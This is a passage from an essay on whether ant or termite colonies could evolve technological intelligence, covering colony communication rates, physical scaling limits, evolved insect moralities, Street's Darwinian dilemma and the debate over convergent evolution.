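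Chorost also suggests how this might evolve. In some species, the larvae digest food that the workers can't, and so act as the colony's stomach. Larvae that exchanged information about what the workers needed could produce better food. Over many generations, the stomach might become a brain. Because memory takes a lot of resources, he sets the story where its benefits would outweigh that burden, on GJ832c, a planet that astronomers had reported around a nearby star. He imagines it with narrow climate zones, where colonies would benefit from trading water for nectar and remembering who had kept their side of the trade. He calls this a just-so story and claims only that it is possible.

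Honeybees show how far there would be to go. A queen lays perhaps 1,500 eggs a day in early summer and the larval stage lasts about six days, so a strong colony has roughly 9,000 larvae. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, reports that a fairy wasp, whose body is as long as three human hairs are wide, has a brain of fewer than 10,000 neurons. Each cell in a honeycomb borders six others at the sides and three at the back. That gives

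$$\frac{9{,}000\times 9}{2}=40{,}500$$

contacts in all. Twenty mammalian neurons with 2,000 synapses each have about as many.

Comparing a larva to a neuron is a bit unfair, because a larva is far more complicated. But the larvae of bees, wasps and ants have no legs, and their antennae are tiny or absent. After six days, each larva storing part of the colony's memory would also pupate, become an adult and fly off. The colony would have to copy its memories into new larvae every week or evolve a caste that never matures.

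If the colony did evolve one, it would contain thousands of immobile animals with permanent connections, which would amount to a brain. Chorost's original claim about separate units therefore still largely holds, even with his remedy.

### Ninety billion neurons in a million heads

A popular calculation suggests that a colony has more than enough neurons. If an ant has 250,000 neurons, a million ants have 250 billion, nearly three times the 86 billion in a human brain.

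The figure for one ant is too high, at least for the species that researchers have counted. Godfrey and Gronenberg, in *Ant brains*, give a range of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 brain cells. They dissolve a brain until only the cell nuclei are left intact, count the nuclei in a few drops of the liquid and scale up. Stolte reports about 90,000 for a desert harvester ant. A fruit fly has slightly more, probably because flying requires a lot of fast visual processing. At 90,000 cells each, the million ants have 90 billion in total, about as many as a human brain.

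But the sum includes neurons that do the same job in every ant. Each ant needs her own neurons to move her legs, so a million ants have a million sets of them. Adding them together is like adding up the memory in a million pocket calculators. Whether the total is meaningful depends on how well the parts are connected.

Ants pass information to each other very slowly. In the maze experiments, Ryabko and Reznikova estimated that scouts passed on about 0.7 bits a minute in one species and 1.1 in another, where one bit is the answer to a single left-or-right question. For a rough comparison, suppose each neuron sends one bit a second. An ant's 90,000 neurons would then send 5.4 million bits a minute inside her head, while she passes about one bit a minute to other ants.

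A colony of a million ants would therefore exchange a million bits a minute between individuals. The human brain, on the same assumption, exchanges about 5 million times as much between its neurons. The colony would need two months to send as many signals as the brain sends in one second. At that rate, 100 million years of colony life would equal about 20 years of signalling in one human brain.

These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and some ants do better. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* reports that longhorn crazy ants around a heavy load leave 1.4 scent marks a second, each carrying about 1.4 bits. That is about two bits a second for the group, although every mark concerns the direction of the nest. Even a hundredfold improvement across the colony would leave it tens of thousands of times short.

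### Liquid brains and solid brains

The links in an ant colony are unstable as well as slow, because the ants move around and no particular pair stays connected. Neurons in a brain stay put, and much of what the brain has learned is in the strength of particular connections between them. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* calls systems like colonies "liquid", in contrast to a solid brain.

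A thousand neurons can have up to 999,000 one-way connections, and learning can adjust each of them separately. If a thousand ants meet at random and can't tell one another apart, none can respond more strongly to one particular sister. Each ant can adjust only how much she signals and how readily she responds, so the group has 2,000 adjustable quantities in total.

Random meetings also make it hard to spread news reliably. Boczkowski, Natale and colleagues (2018), in *Limits on reliable information flows through stochastic populations*, studied a group in which a few members know something and the rest must learn it by observing others at random. If nobody misreads a signal, the number who know can double each round, so the news can reach a million individuals in about 20 rounds.

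If any signal can be mistaken for any other with at least some fixed probability, relayed news becomes untrustworthy, because a listener can't tell a report from an error. Boczkowski and colleagues proved that under these conditions no strategy does much better than waiting to meet an informed individual in person, which takes time in proportion to the size of the group. Desert ants in their experiments had 0.82 interactions a minute. At that rate, 20 rounds take 24 minutes and a million take more than two years.

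The proof holds even if each member has unlimited computing power, so a colony of highly intelligent individuals would have the same difficulty. It also fits the behaviour of the desert ants, as a returning forager took longer to recruit two helpers from a large group than from a small one, even though more ants were available.

Most colonies can avoid this result, however, because it applies only if meetings are random and every part of the communication is unreliable. Desert ants are an extreme case. They effectively had three signals and confused any two of them at least 30% of the time, and at 33% the signals would have been useless. Other species have alarm pheromones that are hard to mistake for anything else. Feinerman and Korman also note that ants tend to stay in particular parts of the nest, so a colony is well mixed within each cluster of workers but fairly stable between clusters,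 which makes it at least slightly solid.

Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, goes further and argues that swarms and brains can in principle compute the same things, but that in practice brains are much faster and scale much better. Both points seem right. A large enough colony, given enough time, could perhaps carry out any calculation, just as people passing slips of paper could, but it would need to finish in time to use the result.

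A more promising reply is that an ant is much cleverer than a neuron. Amos Korman and Ofer Feinerman, in *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* (2025), accept that a network of simple, anonymous, moving animals would be a "pale shadow" of a neural circuit, but each ant has a neural circuit of her own. Some theoretical work suggests that a group can cooperate optimally only if each member has a large memory, and that the memory needed grows with the size of the group.

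If so, an insect civilisation would come from cleverer insects linked by something like language, and a bigger swarm of simple ones would not help much. Colonies seem to have evolved the other way, towards simpler individuals. One reason, according to Korman and Feinerman, may be that animals that have to coordinate do better if they are predictable, and simple behaviour is easier to predict.

### How large could a clever insect be?

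A cleverer insect needs more neurons, and it has to put them somewhere. In *The Size of Man* (1968), the botanist Frits Went argued that much of human technology depends on our being roughly the size we are. *Man- Materials Midden (Environment)* summarises the argument, which begins with diffusion, the random drift of molecules from places where they are common to places where they are rare. The typical time $t$ to drift a distance $x$ is

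$$t=\frac{x^2}{2D}$$

where $D$ measures how easily the molecule moves. Oxygen in water takes about four minutes to cover a millimetre. To cover a metre, a thousand times as far, it takes a million times as long, or about eight years. Large animals therefore need pumps.

Insects get most of their oxygen through a network of air-filled tubes rather than from their blood. Oxygen diffuses about 10,000 times faster in air than in water, and diffusion works very well over a few millimetres. Larger insects also have to pump air by squeezing their bodies, and they need more tubes. Alexander Kaiser and colleagues (2007) found that the tubes take up a larger share of the body in larger beetles, and that space is tightest where the tubes enter the legs.

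The exoskeleton, an insect's hard outer shell, is a separate problem because it makes a large body hard to support. If an animal doubles in length without changing shape, it weighs eight times as much, but the cross-sectional area of its legs is only four times as large, so each square millimetre bears twice the load. An insect also has to shed its shell to grow, and it has little support until the new one hardens.

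These limits don't rule out large brains. Coconut crabs live on land, have exoskeletons and can weigh 4 kilograms. (They breathe with modified gills, so they aren't limited by the insects' system of tubes.) Insect brains are also compact. Stolte gives about 400,000 cells per milligram for the harvester ant and 2 million for a metallic green sweat bee. At those densities, a brain of ten billion cells would weigh 25 grams or 5 grams, and a coconut crab could carry either. The true weight would be higher, because neurons in a larger brain need longer connections, but it would have to be far higher to make such an animal impossible.

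### Fire and hammers

Insects would have trouble using tools such as fire unless they had larger bodies. A wood fire produces heat throughout the burning fuel and loses it from the surface. A fire half as wide in every direction produces an eighth of the heat but loses a quarter as much, so below a certain size it goes out. Futility Closet's *Enlightenment* (2016) quotes Went's observation that a fire just above this size gives about the right warmth for a human in a cave. Ants would have to stay so far away that they couldn't bring enough wood to keep it burning. Peter Stevens's *Patterns in Nature* (1974) describes a small campfire as the smallest fire that is reliable and easy to control.

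This is true of wood and coal, but a candle flame is much smaller than a campfire and burns steadily for hours. Honeybees already make wax, but they would still need a wick and a way to light it, and a flame two centimetres high is larger than the bee. Chorost says he has worked out how colonies could light fires and forge metals, but he leaves out the details. Without fire, it is hard to see how any lineage, whether octopuses or ants, could get from stone to metal or glass.

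Hammers are a problem for ants in particular. Muscle force depends on the muscle's cross-section, so it grows with the square of an animal's length $L$. The distance of the swing grows with $L$. The energy of the blow is force times distance:

$$E\propto L^2\times L=L^3$$

An ant 1/300 as long as a human therefore hits with about 1/27 million of the energy, assuming she swings her hammer at the same speed. If both hammers stop within the same distance, the force of the blow is smaller by the same factor. If both swings took the same time instead, the ant's hammer would also move 300 times more slowly, and $E$ would fall with $L^5$.

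Smaller stones are easier to break, but not by enough to make up for an ant's size. The energy needed to split a stone depends on the area of the new surface, which grows with $L^2$. So an ant trying to split a stone scaled to her own body is still 300 times worse off than a human with a human-sized stone.

Numbers don't solve this, because even if a million ants could strike the same spot at the same instant, they would deliver about 4% of one human blow. Nor do springs. Trap-jaw ants store energy in their heads and snap their jaws shut at more than 30 metres a second, much faster than anyone swings a hammer, but the jaws weigh almost nothing.

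Insects can work on materials in other ways, such as cutting, gluing, dissolving them with acid and using fungi to break down wood. A technology based on chemistry and domesticated microbes might develop a long way without hammers. But it would need some other way to reach high temperatures before it could produce a radio telescope.

### Do sterile workers close off other paths?

A colony's specialists may also make it harder for the lineage to change. Turtle ant soldiers, studied in *Division of labor and brain evolution in insect societies* (Gordon, Zelaya and colleagues, 2019), plug the nest entrance with their shield-shaped heads. Specialisation can affect the brain too. *Complementary brains* (2022) reports that pharaoh ant workers lack the T4 and T5 neurons that flies use to detect movement, while the males have many of them.

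This might trap a lineage. An unusually inventive sterile worker has no offspring, so her genes spread only if relatives who carry them reproduce and the colony as a whole does better. The castes also depend on one another, so a change in one has to suit the rest. A soldier with nimble forelegs instead of a shield might be a better toolmaker, but she couldn't block the nest entrance.

The loss is probably easier to reverse than it looks. Since male pharaoh ants have the missing neurons, the species must still have the genes for making them. In fruit flies, the stem cells that make T4 and T5 neurons produce several other types first. Nobody yet knows where development in the worker ant departs from this sequence. If her stem cells just stop too early, a small change in timing could bring the neurons back.

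More generally, commitment to sterile, specialised roles doesn't in itself stop a lineage from becoming intelligent. Every animal is already a colony of sterile specialists. Liver cells and neurons don't produce eggs or sperm, and they can't leave to live on their own. They descend from free-living cells and have given up far more than worker ants have. Yet animals could evolve brains only because some cells gave up reproducing.

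A hundred million years is enough time for many generations of selection on insect colonies, even though biologists sometimes add that this selection is slow. In social insects, as Gershenson notes, reproduction and selection happen at the level of the colony, and a harvester ant colony takes about five years to start reproducing, which is slow for an insect. At that rate, 100 million years is 20 million generations, while our own ancestors have had about 280,000 since they separated from those of chimpanzees, assuming 25 years per generation. Colonies are also much rarer than ants, and chance matters more in small breeding populations. But many ant species have far more than 10,000 colonies, and geneticists estimate that the human lineage had the genetic diversity of only about 10,000 breeding individuals for much of its history.

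Slow selection therefore can't explain why apes reached technological civilisation first. Colonies' dependence on selection for nearly all their new behaviour matters more. In *Comparative Social Theory*, Wilson (1979) estimated that one gene could mostly replace another in as few as ten generations, but that complex new behaviour would take hundreds or thousands. For harvester ants, that means at least 500 years for each such behaviour, while humans can learn a new one in an afternoon and teach it the next day.

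### A colony of larger animals

Most of these obstacles would disappear if the colony consisted of badger-sized animals with lungs, internal skeletons and dexterous paws instead of insects. Such animals could feed a campfire and use a hammer. If they lived for 20 years, they could also learn a great deal from their elders. A eusocial animal like this seems biologically possible. Naked mole-rats are eusocial mammals and can live for more than 30 years, though they are only about the size of mice.

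Like humans, the badgers would still be separate animals with no synapses between them, so they would need a fast and reliable way to communicate. They might also face a pressure that humans don't, since larger colonies of ants and wasps tend to have workers that are simpler or take fewer resources to raise. If that is what usually happens, it is a problem for colonies in general, and perhaps the most serious one. But the evidence comes from insects, whose workers have fairly routine jobs. In a colony that lived by solving new problems, a less intelligent worker might not be worth the resources it saved.

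Wilson considered a stricter possibility in his 1979 lecture, though he very much doubted it and was probably right to. On this view, there is only one route to a civilisation based on culture, and it might require communication mainly by sight and sound, a body large enough for a brain of ten billion or more neurons, and a society organised like a mammal's rather than an insect's. Every civilisation would then be at least roughly humanlike.

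The requirement for sight and sound seems too narrow, since people who are both deaf and blind can learn language by touch, and some have written books. The important thing seems to be how much information a channel can carry, and touch can carry enough. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) measured speech in 17 languages and found an average rate of about 39 bits a second, over 2,000 times the rate of the ants in the maze. Sounds also have the advantage of fading at once, which leaves room for the next one, while smells linger and mix.

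Ten billion neurons is a plausible order of magnitude, but Wilson gave no argument for that number, and a colony's combined neuron count can exceed it without the colony being able to do physics. The requirement for a mammal-like society is the hardest to assess, because it might only reflect that the one technological species we know is a mammal. Wilson opened the same lecture with an imaginary termite civilisation. He kept the termites' castes, sterile workers and pheromones, but gave them larger brains, a written script and bodies weighing ten kilograms.

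## What would a civilisation of termites value?

Wilson's imaginary termites have universities, where they study the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "termitities". Wilson opens his lecture in the voice of one of their scholars, who calls termites the pinnacle of three billion years of evolution. The scholar believes that moral philosophy has become a precise subject, and that most of its principles are self-evident and universal:

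- Darkness and deep soil are to be loved.
- The caste system is sacred, and a worker that reproduces does evil.
- Personal rights are an evil too.
- Termites should love the siblings who can reproduce, but hate them from the instant they mate.
- Sick or injured termites should gladly give up their bodies as food, since "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat".

Some termite biologists suspect that these principles only reflect how termites happened to evolve. Other scholars refuse to believe that anyone could learn about termite nature from fishes and baboons. They also accuse the biologists of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is. (Critics had said similar things about Wilson's own work on the biology of human social behaviour.)

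Selection could plausibly produce values like these. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

$$rB > C$$

where $r$ is how closely related the two animals are, $B$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and $C$ is the number the helper loses. A permanently sterile worker has no offspring to lose, so $C$ is zero, and any act that helps its relatives on balance can spread. Its survival matters to selection only because it will go on working. Once a worker is too badly injured to do much more, the colony may gain more by eating it.

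Wilson concludes that humans also have a morality specific to their species, which occupies "only a tiny section" of the space of possible moralities. The differences between human societies seem huge to an anthropologist, but they are small compared with the differences a zoologist finds across tens of thousands of social species.

The termites illustrate how a morality could lie outside the human range, but they don't show that the human range is tiny. Showing that would require a way to measure the whole space of possible moralities. The list also mixes moral claims with tastes, such as a love of darkness, which doesn't conflict with human morality. Even eating the sick might be unobjectionable among creatures who want to be eaten. Termites and humans morally disagree only if they judge the same case differently, for example whether a worker who wants to reproduce may do so.

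### Darwin's hive-bees

Darwin had made a similar point about bees roughly a century earlier, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874). He wrote that if people were raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

Darwin argued that a moral sense is very likely to evolve, because any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire one once its intellect was about as developed as ours. In his explanation, hunger and anger are strong for a while and then hard to recall, whereas concern for one's companions is always present. An animal that remembers what it did will therefore compare a desire that has faded with a social instinct it still feels, and regret having followed the desire. Darwin imagines a swallow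 that abandons her chicks to migrate. If she had a human-like memory, she would be in agony when she arrived. Once a species has language, public opinion adds to the pressure to follow the social instincts.

Darwin expected intelligent social animals to all develop a conscience, but not to agree on which actions were right. He explicitly denied that they would all acquire "exactly the same moral sense as ours". He didn't conclude that bees could become intelligent, or that human morality is an illusion.

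The writer Frances Power Cobbe thought that accepting Darwin's theory would destroy morality. Darwin replied that he hoped few people's belief in virtue was so weak, and he pointed out that bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community. Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, finds this reply incomplete. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had suggested that a superior bee would want a milder way to control the population, and Darwin answered that many human societies had used infanticide. But if the good of the community justifies what bees do, Darwin needs to explain why it wouldn't also justify human infanticide whenever it benefits the community.

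Lillehammer also notices that Darwin doesn't separate the bees' surroundings from their inherited nature. Human babies brought up in something like a hive might well grow up to hate it, so the example is more convincing if we imagine that the people had also evolved like bees.

### From different values to doubts about moral truth

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses cases like these in an argument against realism about value. Realists, as she defines them, think that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values, or would value on reflection. Her argument goes roughly like this:

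1. Natural selection strongly influenced what humans tend to value. In nearly every culture, for example, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors with this tendency would have left more descendants.
2. People's considered moral beliefs develop largely out of such tendencies.
3. So if humans had evolved more like social insects, their considered moral beliefs would have been very different. They might have seen their own survival as good only when it was useful to the community.
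4. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values, either selection pushed our ancestors towards believing them or it didn't.
5. If it didn't, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of our moral beliefs were true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
6. If it did, grasping moral truths must have helped our ancestors to reproduce. But there is a better explanation. Parents who felt that they should look after their children did look after them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct.
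7. So realists must either accept that most of our moral beliefs are probably false or defend a poor scientific explanation.

Street concludes that realism is wrong, and that things have value because living creatures value them.

Steps 1 to 3 are only about what people believe, and a moral realist can accept all of them. If they are true, moral belief is contingent.

Street doesn't think evolution casts the same doubt on beliefs about fires or predators. To explain why it helped our ancestors to notice fires, we have to mention that there were fires, which could burn them. To explain why it helped them to value their children, we don't have to mention that children really are valuable. Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, had argued along similar lines that an objective morality would be redundant, because humans would think about right and wrong in the same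 way without it. (This removes one reason to believe in an objective morality, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one.)

### Can reasoning correct evolved values?

Many people notice that they tend to favour their own group and decide that this is unfair. Perhaps termite philosophers could come to see their caste system as unfair in the same way. Lillehammer describes a similar argument by the philosopher Peter Singer, who accepts that our capacity to reason evolved but thinks it lets us follow standards of argument that don't depend on what helps our genes.

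Singer was following Sidgwick, who thought careful reflection reveals a few moral axioms as clearly as it reveals the axioms of arithmetic. One is that, from the point of view of the universe, any individual's good matters as much as any other's. If humans had evolved like bees, they might never have discovered this axiom, but they might never have discovered much mathematics either, and that is no reason to doubt mathematics.

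Street replies that people reasoning about values always judge some of them by others. If selection has pushed all of them in directions unrelated to the truth, comparing them with each other won't correct this. Wilson had described a similar problem in 1979, writing that humans must use some inborn values to choose among others. Termite reformers would have this problem too. They would be much more likely to object that eating the sick wastes good workers than that it violates a worker's rights.

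Sidgwick's axioms show how hard it is to know which principles any rational creature would accept. He also thought it self-evident that one ought to aim at one's own good, and he despaired of reconciling this with the general good. A termite philosopher might never have had this problem, because concern for its own good wouldn't have seemed obviously rational. The axiom that everyone's good matters equally looks more promising. Termites could easily accept it within a colony, though they might find it as hard to extend to rival colonies as humans have found it to extend to foreigners.

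Sidgwick's comparison of morality with arithmetic is weaker than he hoped. Termites would have to agree with us about arithmetic to build a working nuclear reactor, but they wouldn't have to agree with us about personal rights.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that the argument proves too much. If it works against realism about reasons for action, it should also work against realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that what counts as a good reason to believe something depends on our attitudes. Street thinks her argument can be extended this far, so the reply will persuade only those who find the conclusion absurd.

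Other realists defend one of the options in Street's dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes evolved to track moral facts, arguing that the main objections to it all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have a tenable option whether a particular claim about value is true or false. On this view, evolutionary theory adds nothing to the serious worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

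Even if reasoning can improve values, a species may only be able to move so far from what it evolved to value. Wilson argued that genes hold culture "on a leash". If a culture persuaded everyone to be celibate, for example, any genetic tendency to resist it would spread. But complex new behaviour evolves slowly, so a culture could depart from its members' inherited tendencies for a very long time.

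### Norms that any civilisation might need

Different species might also arrive at some of the same norms because they face some of the same problems. Darwin observed that no tribe could hold together if murder, robbery and treachery were common among its members, although he added that people often approved of such acts against outsiders. The members of a species have to rely on what others tell them to accumulate science, so a termite civilisation whose scholars routinely made up their results would be unlikely to build radio telescopes. Wilson's termites also trade with other colonies, which would be difficult if every colony always cheated.

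Ruse and Wilson reject the idea that some moral premises would be best for any civilised species, saying there is no evidence for it and a great deal against it. But nobody has observed a second civilised species, so they have to argue from how idiosyncratic evolution is in general. They imagine intelligent aliens who approve of cannibalism, incest, killing their parents and eating one another's faeces. Such aliens could still punish liars and keep their bargains, so the example does not rule out some moral premises that suit every civilised species.

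So the moralities of different civilisations probably overlap, but perhaps only a little. For example, a termite civilisation could forbid deceiving colleagues and still hold its castes sacred.

Even a large overlap in values wouldn't answer Street. If every civilisation condemns lying because cooperation breaks down without trust, the effects of lying explain the agreement, and no independent moral truth is needed. Some realists would reply that moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what allows creatures to live together well. Selection could then have led our ancestors to notice them, much as it led them to notice fires. Street thinks the same problem returns when we have to say which natural facts are the moral ones. Humans would rely on human values to decide, and termites might reach a different answer.

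### Would civilised termites keep their values?

If several lineages could reach human-level intelligence, the termite story illustrates how different their values might be. It is not evidence that termites, or any lineage besides ours, could have reached it, because Wilson assumes that the termites became civilised. Darwin's argument likewise starts from a bee that already has a human-like intellect. The philosophical point requires only that we can imagine such creatures.

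Wilson also lets his termites keep their old values while nearly everything else about them changes, which may be unrealistic. A colony loses little by eating an injured forager with two weeks of work left, but it would lose far more by eating an injured engineer who took ten years to train and might recover and work for another fifteen. By Hamilton's rule, selection would act against a tendency to eat such engineers if it left their relatives with fewer offspring. The termites might also notice the waste themselves.

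Some values might make it harder for a lineage to reach human-level intelligence at all. Suppose that 90 out of 100 eusocial lineages have a value that gets in the way of accumulating knowledge. They each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching human-level intelligence, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the other ten. These numbers are invented, but the expected share of civilisations with the value would then be

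$$\frac{90\times 0.0001}{90\times 0.0001+10\times 0.001}\approx 47\%$$

although 90% of the lineages have it. A survey of today's social animals could therefore be a poor guide to the values of civilisations.

Wilson raised, but doubted, an extreme version of this, in which only one route leads to civilisation and it requires roughly humanlike senses, brains and societies. If so, all civilisations might share an ethics, and Wilson thought researchers could then derive a truly universal set of moral premises by studying evolution. Otherwise, he expected each intelligent species to have its own inborn moral tendencies.

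Every civilisation would share an ethics of this kind because no civilisation could arise without it. That wouldn't make the ethics true independently of what those civilisations value, so it would be universal in a weaker sense than moral realists want.

It's also doubtful that a single route to intelligence would produce a single ethics. Besides social insects, Street uses lions and bonobos as examples. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't their own, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards. Bonobos have sex with many partners in many situations. Both species are mammals that live in groups and communicate partly by sight and sound, so their descendants could meet Wilson's conditions if they evolved large enough brains. They might still disagree with each other, and with us, about infanticide and sexual fidelity. They would share the values that the route required, but nobody knows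 how many those would be.

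## Does evolution repeat itself?

Biologists can check how often evolution has produced simpler traits more than once, though they can't directly check how many routes lead to human-level intelligence. Conway Morris thinks the record makes a humanlike mind close to inevitable. *A Convergence of Minds* quotes Gould's view that if the history of life were rerun from the Cambrian, the chance would be "vanishingly small that anything like a human intelligence would grace the replay". This remark contradicts Conway Morris's view because it is about intelligence, unlike Gould's remark about *Homo sapiens*.

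### A lottery in the Cambrian

Gould's evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in the Canadian Rockies that formed around 511 million years ago, according to the magazine Natural History. Its animals include early members of many modern phyla (the broadest groups of animals, such as chordates and arthropods). They also include odd creatures such as *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a flexible snout with a claw at the end. Gould thought many of these odd creatures had body plans unlike those of any living animal, and that nearly all of these body plans soon disappeared.

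He then argued that no biologist visiting the Cambrian could have predicted which animals would survive. According to *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015), he thought that complexity, specialisation and abundance would have been no guide. He concluded that survival was close to a lottery, and that the few survivors limited what animals could later become.

Suppose there were 30 body plans and 10 survived, with each equally likely to survive. There are about 30 million possible sets of 10 survivors, so a replay would almost never produce the same animals. But any particular body plan would survive in a third of replays. If human-level intelligence required only that chordates survive, random survival would reduce its chance only to a third of what it would otherwise have been.

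Gould's argument therefore needs a series of lotteries, and he did describe others. Land vertebrates descend from lobe-finned fish, whose survival he thought improbable, and mammals diversified only after the dinosaurs died out. If our lineage had a one in three chance of surviving each of ten lotteries, its chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 59,049. But this is the chance of human-level intelligence evolving only if no other lineage could have evolved it after ours died out.

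Palaeontologists have since classified many of the strange Burgess animals as early side branches of groups that still exist. *Hallucigenia*, for example, turned out to be an early relative of velvet worms. Powell and Mariscal think the dispute remains unresolved, even though this seems to weaken Gould's case. They argue that the new classification relied on features the fossils share with later animals and set aside the odd combinations of features that had interested him. And if Cambrian animals were less varied than he believed, his opponents have a problem too, because they can't say the best body plans won a competition if few competed. Both points seem fair. The reclassification suggests that fewer body plans competed, but it doesn't explain why some survived.

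### Conway Morris changes sides

In *Wonderful Life*, Gould celebrated the work of Conway Morris and other palaeontologists on the Burgess Shale. According to *A Convergence of Minds*, Gould credited a 1985 paper by Conway Morris with inspiring his conclusions. But Conway Morris wrote *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) as a rebuttal to Gould, and then *Life's Solution* (2003), subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

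He argues that physics and chemistry leave only a few good solutions to most biological problems, so lineages that face the same problem keep evolving the same ones. The camera eyes of octopuses and vertebrates are the standard example, and farming by ants and termites is another. His paper *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* adds cases from microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two of the oldest branches of life, independently evolved a rotary motor that drives a whip-like tail. Some members of both groups also independently evolved to live in very hot or very salty water.

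Conway Morris applies the same reasoning to minds. Monkeys in the Americas evolved large brains separately from monkeys in Africa and Asia, and he concludes that once there were primates, large brains were inevitable. He also counts crows, dolphins and octopuses as independent cases of intelligence. He thinks that if our ancestors had failed, one of several other animals could have taken their place. The World's *Debate over evolution* lists octopuses, crows and chimpanzees as his candidates.

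His later books also draw theological conclusions from convergence, which has made some biologists suspicious of the whole argument. But the biology doesn't depend on the theology, and Richard Dawkins, an atheist, has a similar view of how predictable evolution is.

### Coyne's objection

The biologist Jerry Coyne thinks Conway Morris's examples of repeated evolution, however many there are, can't show that humanlike intelligence would also evolve repeatedly. On his website Why Evolution Is True, he writes that eyes have evolved independently about forty times, but humanlike intelligence only once. The elephant's trunk, an example Lineweaver also uses, has more than 40,000 muscles. It too evolved only once, and nobody claims that evolution was bound to produce it.

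That seems right about eyes. Their forty independent origins show that selection can find a good optical design from many starting points, but they give no reason to expect a species that builds radio telescopes. Conway Morris's examples of large brains and tool use are stronger evidence, since these are plausible ingredients of human-level intelligence. But even if every ingredient is common, the full combination may be very rare.

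Coyne also points out that evolution often fails to repeat itself, and that people rarely notice because the evidence is the absence of an animal. Australia's marsupials include moles, gliders that look like flying squirrels and, until 1936, a wolf-like predator, but nothing like a bat, a giraffe, an elephant or a monkey. High intelligence didn't evolve in Australia either, which is a reason to doubt that it's predictable.

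This is good evidence that intelligence isn't close to certain to evolve on any one continent, but weaker evidence about the whole Earth. Powell and Mariscal mention that most of the 70 or so lineages with simple eyespots never evolved an eye with a lens. If each of 70 lineages had only a 5% chance of evolving one, at least one would still do so in 97% of replays of evolution. So a trait can be likely to evolve somewhere on Earth even if it fails to evolve in nearly every lineage.

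Coyne finally argues that anyone who thinks humans were inevitable must also think that apes, primates, mammals, and so on back through dozens of ancestors were inevitable. This is a sound objection to the claim that *Homo sapiens* would evolve again. It is a sound objection to the claim that human-level intelligence would evolve again in any body only if our ancestors' route was the only one, and Sagan replied to Mayr that there might be many.

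### Which repetitions count against Gould?

Gould knew that evolution repeats itself. In crustaceans, for instance, front walking legs have repeatedly evolved into feeding limbs. He treated this as parallel evolution because all crustaceans inherited the same way of building limbs. The repetition depended on crustaceans having evolved at all.

Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetition", in which selection acts on shared inherited machinery that could easily have been different. They reserve "true convergence" for the rest. Only true convergence counts against Gould, so the number of times a trait has evolved means little by itself. To judge how strong a case is, they look at three things:

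- **Independence:** how little the lineages rely on the same inherited machinery to produce the trait.
- **Specificity:** how detailed the resemblance is.
- **Scope:** how common the conditions are that the trait requires.

| Repeated trait | Times evolved | As evidence against Gould |
|---|---|---|
| Insects and spiders that mimic ants | More than 70 | Weak, because it requires ants |
| Flowers suited to beetles | More than 20 | Weak, because it requires beetles |
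| Flowers suited to hummingbirds | Nearly 20 | Weak, because the plants are close relatives |
| Reduced pelvic armour in sticklebacks | In many separate lakes | Weak, because the fish switch off the same gene |
| Streamlined bodies in fast swimmers | Many | Weak, because the description is so general |
| Ears with a vibrating drum | More than 20 in insects, and also in vertebrates | Stronger, because insects and vertebrates build them very differently |
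| Eyes that form images | About 40, by Coyne's count | Among the strongest |

Gould would have accepted the example of streamlined bodies, since he agreed that physics limits the general form of animals. But he thought that "almost every interesting event" in the history of life was contingent. Powell and Mariscal object that he never explained why the general limits are uninteresting. Both sides risk winning by definition, one by calling every repeated trait vague and the other by describing traits vaguely enough to be sure of finding repeats.

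### Eyes as a test case

Eyes do well on specificity and scope. A camera eye has a lens and a retina in a particular arrangement, which is much more specific than "something that detects light". Such eyes have evolved in vertebrates, molluscs, jellyfish and their relatives, and arthropods, and even some single-celled organisms have something similar. The conditions are also very common, since sunlight reaches most habitats and optics is the same everywhere. Different lineages even use different proteins to make their lenses transparent, which suggests that evolving a lens didn't depend on happening to have one particular protein.

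It is hard to tell how independently eyes evolved in different lineages. Animals as different as flies and mice use versions of the same gene, *Pax-6*, to start building an eye. Their common ancestor probably also had the two main types of light-sensitive cell. Gould used facts like these to argue that eyes evolved less independently than it seems.

Powell and Mariscal think eyes still count as a case of evolution repeating itself, despite this objection. The common ancestor probably had no complex eyes, so later lineages still had to evolve the lens and the rest of the structure separately. *Pax-6* also triggers eye growth without determining what sort of eye an animal grows. In 1995, Walter Gehring's laboratory activated the mouse version of the gene in parts of a fly that don't normally have eyes, and the fly grew extra fly eyes there. Sharing the gene therefore doesn't explain why octopuses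 and vertebrates have such similar eyes.

The light-sensitive cells are a harder problem, because if they evolved only once, all forty eyes might depend on one lucky event. Powell and Mariscal reply that something can evolve once without being improbable, but they admit that nobody knows how likely these cells were to evolve. Complex eyes would therefore probably evolve again if the replay started with animals that already had light-sensitive cells, but it's an open question whether they would if it started with the origin of life.

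### Lizards on four islands

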